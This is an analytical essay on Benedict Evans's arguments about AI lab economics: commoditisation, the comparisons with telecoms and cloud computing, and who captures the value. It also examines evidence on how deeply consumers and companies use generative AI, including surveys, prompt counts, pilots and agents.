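Evans's main precedent is the mobile phone network. Since May 2025 he has charted mobile data traffic against telecoms shares to show that lower prices bring more use but not necessarily more profit. In the Lenny's interview, as Podcast Digest summarises it, he said that the world uses 1,500 to 2,000 times as much mobile data as in 2010, while telecoms shares "have gone nowhere in 25 years". The operators built the networks, but other companies built the services and made the money from them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that people will buy intelligence on a meter, like electricity or water. Evans replied that somebody needed to explain the utility industry's margins to Altman, implying that they are low.

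Share prices make the operators' record look somewhat worse than it was. Telecoms companies pay out much of their profit as dividends, which ordinary share indexes exclude, and 25 years ago the industry had just come out of a bubble. Evans's slides avoid the bubble by starting in 2010. Even so, the operators did not earn a good return, given how useful their networks are.

The parallel fits the AI business of 2026 in several ways. Each extra token costs money to produce, as each extra megabyte did on a crowded phone network, whereas another copy of Windows cost Microsoft almost nothing. Capacity is short, and customers pay by the token, which has little to do with what the result is worth to them. Evans compares one heavy user's monthly token bill of $1.5 million with the $50,000 mobile data bills of 2010. Phone operators eventually settled on flat-rate plans with caps, and much of their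 traffic moved to wifi. He suggests that labs may also adopt such plans and that some of the work may move to models on customers' own devices.

The comparison with phone companies is weaker on what customers buy. A megabyte is the same on every network, and the operators bought their equipment from the same few manufacturers, so they all got each new generation at about the same time. Labs make their own models, and the newest can do jobs that last year's couldn't. While models improve this quickly, a lab that is a few months ahead can charge for its lead. If progress slowed, rivals would catch up and the lab would look much more like a phone company.

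Labs also sell their own applications. Mobile operators tried this too, and Evans's list of forgotten mobile ideas includes "decks", the operators' own menus of services, and Joyn, a messaging service they launched together. But no operator had a product on the scale of ChatGPT.

Evans also says the business should end up looking more like cloud computing than Windows, a comparison that is more favorable to the labs. Nobody using Snap cares whether it runs on Amazon's cloud or Google's, so neither company has any power over Snap's product. But Azhar estimates that the large cloud businesses had gross margins of 50% to 60% until about five years ago. TSMC, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips, has no control over the software that runs on them either, and it is very profitable. Evans may well be right that models will be infrastructure, but some infrastructure companies, such as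 TSMC, are more profitable than others, such as phone companies.

### How a lab might escape

In November 2025 Evans suggested two strategies for a lab whose models were commodities. It could move down the stack and win on scale, as aircraft and chip makers do, or up the stack and win on products and network effects, as software companies do.

Scale protects a company by driving out competitors. As the cost of a leading chip factory doubled every four years, a pattern known as Rock's Law, the number of companies at the cutting edge fell from dozens to essentially one. Something similar could happen to the labs. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the cost of the models then in training at nearly $1 billion each, and expected $5 billion or $10 billion by 2025 and 2026. At those prices, few companies could do what DeepSeek did. Evans accepts that only a handful may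 survive, but doesn't think this guarantees good margins, because some of the survivors will use their models to support other businesses. Google, for instance, could sell its models at cost and still make money from search. In his view, the spending may only allow a lab to compete.

OpenAI has made the fullest case for a lasting advantage higher up the stack. Evans describes Altman's plan as owning every layer from chips to applications and letting other companies build on each one. Users would connect shopping, travel and work services through their ChatGPT accounts. This would give OpenAI a network effect, with more users attracting more services and those services attracting more users.

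Evans doubts that this will work. He argues that simple standard connections between products tend to fail because real tasks soon run into exceptions that need the product's own screens and a human decision. Companies also don't want to become an invisible supplier to someone else's chatbot. And if the connections do work, a developer can support both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with much less code than it takes to write an app for both iPhone and Android. AI can write that code anyway, which seems to make it easy to leave one platform for a similar one.

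In May 2025 Evans called ChatGPT the only AI brand with consumer awareness. In November he charted weekly use in five countries and wrote that models might be close to commodities, but that market position "is not, so far". His later essay treats ChatGPT's position as fragile, because when products look alike, competition shifts to brand and distribution, and Google and Meta can put their chatbots in front of billions of existing users. Microsoft beat Netscape, the early leader in web browsers, in much the same way, but the victory mattered less than Microsoft expected because other companies built the websites that made the money.

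Anthropic is harder for Evans to explain. In the same essay he wrote that it had "close to zero consumer awareness", and it had no network effect or older business to support it. By his reasoning that leaves only execution, which he says is not a strategy. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, mostly from customers who pay by the token and could have bought something cheaper.

A lab could also gain a lead that lasts. Evans says this could come from proprietary data or from continuous learning, in which a model would keep improving from its use after release. More users would then make the model better, which would attract more users. He says that nobody can plan for such a breakthrough, which is reasonable advice for a company but a weak basis for a forecast. He doesn't discuss a third way, using the best model to speed up AI research. Competitors could still catch up by copying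 the lab's methods or hiring its staff, but they would have less time to do it.

### Where the money is going

Philipp Dubach argued in November 2025 that Evans was too cautious. He thought the evidence already favoured commoditisation, with OpenAI's prices down 97% since GPT-3, and that value was going to applications and integration. One example was the consulting firm Accenture, which expected $3 billion of generative AI bookings in its 2025 financial year. Dubach wrote that the revenue was coming from such projects, not from the models. That claim has not held up, since Anthropic alone now takes in more than five times as much in a single quarter.

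The labs' revenue overstates the value they capture, though, because they pass much of it on to the companies that run their data centres. Azhar told excessreturnspod that these hosting companies were capturing most of the value because they control working capacity, the scarcest resource. He estimated the labs' share at about 9% in early 2025 and 11% a year later. Total revenue tripled over that year, so the amount going to the labs grew about 3.7-fold, from a small base. The share going to applications was rising too. Evans is right so far that the labs keep only a small part of the value, but most of the rest has gone to the hosting companies rather than to applications.

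Hosting may not stay so profitable once capacity catches up with demand, and the profits may not move to the applications. Cheap coding makes it easier to start a software company, but also to copy one. Azhar describes a future in which general-purpose models replace many applications, free models are good enough for most people, and greater efficiency reduces the need for data centres. Competition would then reduce margins at every level, and users would keep most of the benefit, as they did with America's railways in the nineteenth century. Evans answers that most people will never ask a model to build their tools, so they will go on paying companies that have worked out what the tools should do. If he is wrong, the application companies will have the same trouble with pricing power that he predicts for the labs.

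## How deeply people and companies use generative AI

Evans bases his belief that most people won't build their own tools partly on how they use ChatGPT today. In May 2026 he described consumer use as "a mile wide and an inch deep", meaning that many people use chatbots but few use them much.

Depth of use can mean several things that don't always go together: how many people use a product (reach), how often they use it (frequency), how much worse off they would be without it (dependence), and whether they pay for it (payment). For example, people depend on smoke alarms they almost never touch, and many pay for gyms they don't visit.

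By May 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, up from 800 million six months earlier. Only about 5% of them, or some 45 million people, paid. This is weak evidence about how much people depend on ChatGPT because, as the product design writer Budd (2026) points out, people did not pay to search Google either. The small share of paying users is mainly a problem for OpenAI, which has to cover the cost of serving everyone else. Evans explained OpenAI's move into advertising partly as a way to cover that cost, and partly as a way to give free users its best models in the hope that they would use them more.

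Evans's argument is stronger on how often people use chatbots. In his May 2025 essay *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, he wrote that between 5% and 15% of people used a chatbot daily, while at least twice as many knew how to use one but found it useful only about once a week. He accepted that chatbots had spread faster than PCs or smartphones, but anyone can open a website, whereas earlier users had to buy a device or wait for broadband. He also asked why Sam Altman always announced weekly user numbers, when social media companies had learned to judge themselves by daily ones.

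Evans found much the same pattern in later surveys. In November 2025 he charted ten American surveys, which he called "early, scattered and inconsistent", and still saw a clear gap between weekly and daily use. His May 2026 chart uses Bick and colleagues' survey of adults from November 2025, Pew's of 13- to 17-year-olds from October 2025 and Gallup's of 14- to 29-year-olds from March 2026. Because the age groups differ, the chart can't show whether daily use is growing.

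The surveys also measure only chatbot use. Deloitte, for example, asked about "purpose-built" tools such as ChatGPT, so a person who only reads the AI summary above some search results may not count. Evans thinks most people may end up using AI as a feature inside other products. If so, daily chatbot use could stay low even as AI becomes part of everyday life.

### A thousand prompts a year

Evans's most precise claim about depth of use comes from "Wrapped", OpenAI's summary of each user's year on ChatGPT. Users reported how many messages they had sent in 2025 and their usage rank, such as top 5% or top 20%. Evans concluded from these reports that 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages, so ChatGPT "isn't a daily essential for at least 80% of users, so far".

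The conclusion doesn't follow. A thousand messages a year is 2.7 a day, so someone who sends two every day falls short of 1,000, with 730. Someone who joined in July and sent five a day would also fall short, with about 920.

In early 2026, Evans calculated that a thousand messages a year is "less than three prompts per day". In the next paragraph, however, he supposed that 80% of users were using ChatGPT "a couple of times a week at most". A thousand messages a year is about 19 a week, which could mean two long sessions or a few questions every day.

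Self-reporting is probably a smaller problem. Heavy users are more likely to share their totals, but that wouldn't change the cutoff for the top 20% if OpenAI supplied the rankings. Made-up totals, or too few reports from people near the cutoff, could change it.

UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of an analysis by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, provides figures for a rough check. It reports about 2.5 billion messages a day from more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, or about 3.6 messages per user per day and 1,300 a year. If 80% of those users sent fewer than 1,000 a year, the other 20% must have averaged at least 2,500, or about seven a day. If the lighter users averaged 500 a year, the heavier ones averaged about 4,500.

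So Evans's total is plausible, but "an inch deep" is a poor description of the top fifth, who would number about 140 million. That is about three times as many people as paid for ChatGPT even in 2026, so many heavy users must use it for free. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

The surveys are better evidence than the prompt count that most users don't open a chatbot every day. Taken literally, the figures in Evans's 2025 essay imply that at most a third of regular users are daily users. This doesn't show whether the rest would miss chatbots. Daily use is a sensible test for a social network, where friends post every day, but less so for something people turn to when they have a problem.

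### Why people don't use it more

Evans gives several explanations for light use. The simplest is that a chatbot opens with a blank screen, while ordinary software has menus that show what it can do. The user has to think of a task and then guess whether the model will be good at it, which is difficult because models do some hard things well and some easy things badly.

Evans illustrates this with the first software spreadsheets. An accountant who saw one would have known at once what it was for, because it did in seconds the recalculations that accountants did by hand. A lawyer would have thought "very cool, but…". The lawyer might eventually have found a use for it, perhaps tracking billable hours, but that use wouldn't have been obvious from the demonstration. By this account, generative AI is as obviously useful to programmers as spreadsheets were to accountants, but most other people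 are in the lawyer's position.

Errors make it even harder to find uses. In the May 2025 edition, Evans (2025) suggested that LLMs suit tasks that are easy to explain to an intern, and asked what people could do with a tool that might get things wrong. Six months later, he saw no sign that errors would go away, so the important questions were whether they did any harm and how easily someone could catch them. A marketing manager can glance through 300 draft advertisements and throw out the bad ones. But a lawyer has to read the contract to find out whether a summary has left out an important clause, which takes up the time the summary was meant to save.

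OpenAI describes a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans thinks this is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT isn't yet a product most people clearly want. A better model would help with errors, but it may not help someone who can't think of anything to ask. As models improve, not knowing what to ask should account for more of the remaining problem.

Evans applied the argument to the workplace in his September 2026 essay. A very good divorce lawyer spends the day thinking about cases and clients, not about what better legal software would do. Big Medium quotes an earlier version from his newsletter, where he says that users of successful software generally "didn't see the problem" it solved. This is why labs and software companies now send "forward-deployed engineers" into customers' offices to spot tasks that the staff no longer notice.

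One advantage of a chatbot over a spreadsheet is that a lawyer can ask ChatGPT how to run a law practice differently and get a usable list of ideas. But the lawyer still has to think of asking, and having the list doesn't mean the firm will adopt any of the ideas.

### What companies have done with it

Most US employees have yet to use AI at work, according to a two-year study by the polling company Gallup and two partners that Chalfant (2026) reports on in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*. In the study, 54% say they haven't used it at work, 28% use it at least weekly, and about 18% use it less often. Roughly six in ten of those who have tried it at work therefore use it every week. Evans had charted Gallup's earlier figures for seven industries and asked how people would get from "I used it last week" to depending on it daily, but most employees haven't yet started using it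 at work.

People who use generative AI seem to gain something from it. Jones (2026) found in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that users report gains in speed and creativity, but that they are also more likely to already have good jobs. This fits Evans's suspicion that chatbots suit people who have flexible work and look for ways to improve it. It also makes the gains harder to attribute to AI. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort.

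Evans would call this "absorb", the first of three ways companies use a new technology, in which they do old things better. Later they "innovate", by doing things that were impossible before, and some "disrupt" a market by changing the question its customers ask. A call centre might absorb AI by using it to summarise calls, and innovate by using it to analyse a million calls a day and report what it finds. Evans's example of disruption is recorded music. People first asked whether they could avoid buying a CD, and later whether they could have all the music there is.

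Most of the successes he lists are of the first kind, in coding, marketing, customer support and back-office work. Some of them reach people who never open a chatbot. In 2025 Google told investors that advertisers who switched on its AI tools typically saw 14% more conversions, such as sales or sign-ups, and Meta credited a new recommendation model with 5% more conversions on Instagram. Both figures come from the companies selling the ads, but this use of AI is commercially important, and surveys of chatbot habits would miss it.

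Other projects have moved slowly. In a Morgan Stanley survey from September 2025, a quarter of chief information officers had put at least one LLM project into service, and 40% planned nothing until at least 2026. Evans also charted figures from the consulting firm Bain under the heading "Everyone has a pilot". They covered ten business functions from late 2023 to autumn 2025 and separated pilots from systems in regular use.

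It is less clear how many pilots succeed. *Benedict Evans's (former a16z partner) Autumn update on AI* (2025), a reader's summary of the November edition, mentions an MIT report that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. In his September 2026 essay, Evans wrote that roughly half of pilots work, which he considers normal. The difference may depend on whether a pilot has to raise profits to count as a success.

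Even if half its pilots work, a company with 300 workflows that runs ten pilots a year would need 60 years to get through them all. The alternative is to give everyone a chatbot, which most big companies have done. Evans says a few employees then use it a lot, a larger group use it a couple of times a week, and many hardly use it at all. He expects no better from this than from giving everyone a PC and Lotus 1-2-3, an early spreadsheet program, in 1983. That was worth doing, but it wasn't how a company made its invoice processing efficient. Changing how a company pays its suppliers can involve 500 people in five departments, and no single employee can decide to do it.

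Evans adds that companies move work out of improvised tools once it becomes routine. A firm that hires five graduates a year can manage with email and a shared spreadsheet, while PwC, which hires 3,000 to 4,000, needs dedicated software with audit and security features. He counts chatbots among the improvised tools, along with Excel and email. Once people depend on a chatbot for a task, their company might therefore buy an application to do it instead. Low chatbot use would then be a poor measure of how much the company relies on AI.

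Evans uses cloud computing, which he calls old and boring, to show how long adoption can take. In a 2025 Goldman Sachs survey, chief information officers reported that only about 30% of their companies' workloads were in the public cloud, more than a decade after the survey's first figures. He expects even the obvious uses of AI to take another 20 years to deploy. Cloud computing shows that slow adoption can still support a very large business. But the servers companies are buying now won't last 20 years, so their owners need customers to adopt AI faster than that.

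The financial effects so far look small. The May 2026 edition includes a chart from an Atlanta Fed study by Baslandze and colleagues, who surveyed American finance chiefs in December 2025 about AI's effects on productivity, decisions, customer service, costs and new revenue. The chart's scale stops at 4%, even though it covers both results for 2025 and expectations for 2026. Evans remarks that uses that are easy to deploy are hard to measure, and vice versa, so these answers probably miss some of the benefit.

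Coding is the clear exception. Mark Zuckerberg said that one or two people were now building in a week what would previously have taken dozens of people months. Programming has almost everything Evans thinks other work lacks. Programmers build tools, can see what to ask for, and can run the code to find many of the mistakes. Coding therefore supports his explanation, but it is a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread through law or sales.

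### Tasks and jobs

Companies can use AI deeply without replacing people. Evans distinguishes a task, which is work someone can hand over, from a job, which is the reason for doing that work. For elevator attendants, the two were nearly the same. Otis launched an automatic elevator in 1950, and, as Evans puts it, the entire job became a button. But accountants kept their jobs through adding machines, computers and spreadsheets, and their share of American employment grew. Because calculation became cheaper, companies asked accountants for more analysis.

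Supermarket barcodes show what can happen when a task comes to take almost no work. Shops began using them in 1974, and Evans says automated stock control let the average American supermarket carry five times as many products. Bigger stores and more varied tastes presumably contributed too. Still, a manager in 1970 who thought of barcodes only as a way to save on clerks would have missed their larger effect on the range of products a store could carry.

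The distinction between a job and a task is much easier to apply in hindsight. Evans asks, but doesn't answer, whether outsourcing work in the Philippines, which provides two million jobs and 8% of the country's GDP, is a job or a task. The answer depends largely on how much is left for people after AI takes over the tasks. He thinks what remains is taste, implicit knowledge and new ideas, whereas a model tends to give the answer most people would give. But models that settle open problems in mathematics do more than that, so less may remain than he thinks, at least where someone can check the results.

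### What agents could change

The main objection to Evans is that people use AI shallowly because the products are still at an early stage. A chatbot only responds to questions, but an agent can carry out a whole piece of work, so people might come to rely on AI without learning new habits. Agents would also make the number of prompts a worse measure of how deeply people use AI, because a single instruction can start hours of work.

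Some evidence from late 2026 supports this. Anthropic earns most of its fast-growing revenue from customers who pay by the token, so some of them must be using its models very heavily. Rike and Buchanan (2026) noted in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that in November OpenAI announced a wallet that lets its agents make purchases, and Databricks announced autonomous agents for companies. But these launches don't show that customers have handed over much work.

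Occasional use of AI may have seriously damaged the design company Canva. Novaknown's *Canva Hits 1,271 Jobs After Its Users Drifted to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Canva is cutting 22% of its staff after losing 12 million monthly users, and that some of its customers now make their posters in ChatGPT. Canva's chief executive blamed slower growth, and the company disputes that AI is the cause. If Novaknown is right, though, people who need a flyer twice a year can hurt a software company without using AI daily. The plain chatbot, which Evans considers a terrible way to use a model, would also have been enough for them.

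Evans replies that deployment always takes time, and the workplace figures support him. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, more than half of American employees hadn't used AI at work, and frequent users had mostly used it to search and write faster. But his reply is hard to test, because it would explain low use in almost any year. In 2025 Evans had been more careful, saying that the gap might be a "time problem" or a "product problem". If it is only a matter of time, the same survey should find a growing share of weekly users becoming daily users, even if chatbots hardly change.

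Agents would solve only part of the product problem. With an agent that waits for instructions, the divorce lawyer still has to notice which tasks to hand over. An agent that monitored the firm's work and suggested tasks would remove that difficulty, but the firm would still have to give it access to confidential files and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Evans's account of slow change therefore applies much more to large organisations than to a small business owner who can let an agent handle the invoices right away.
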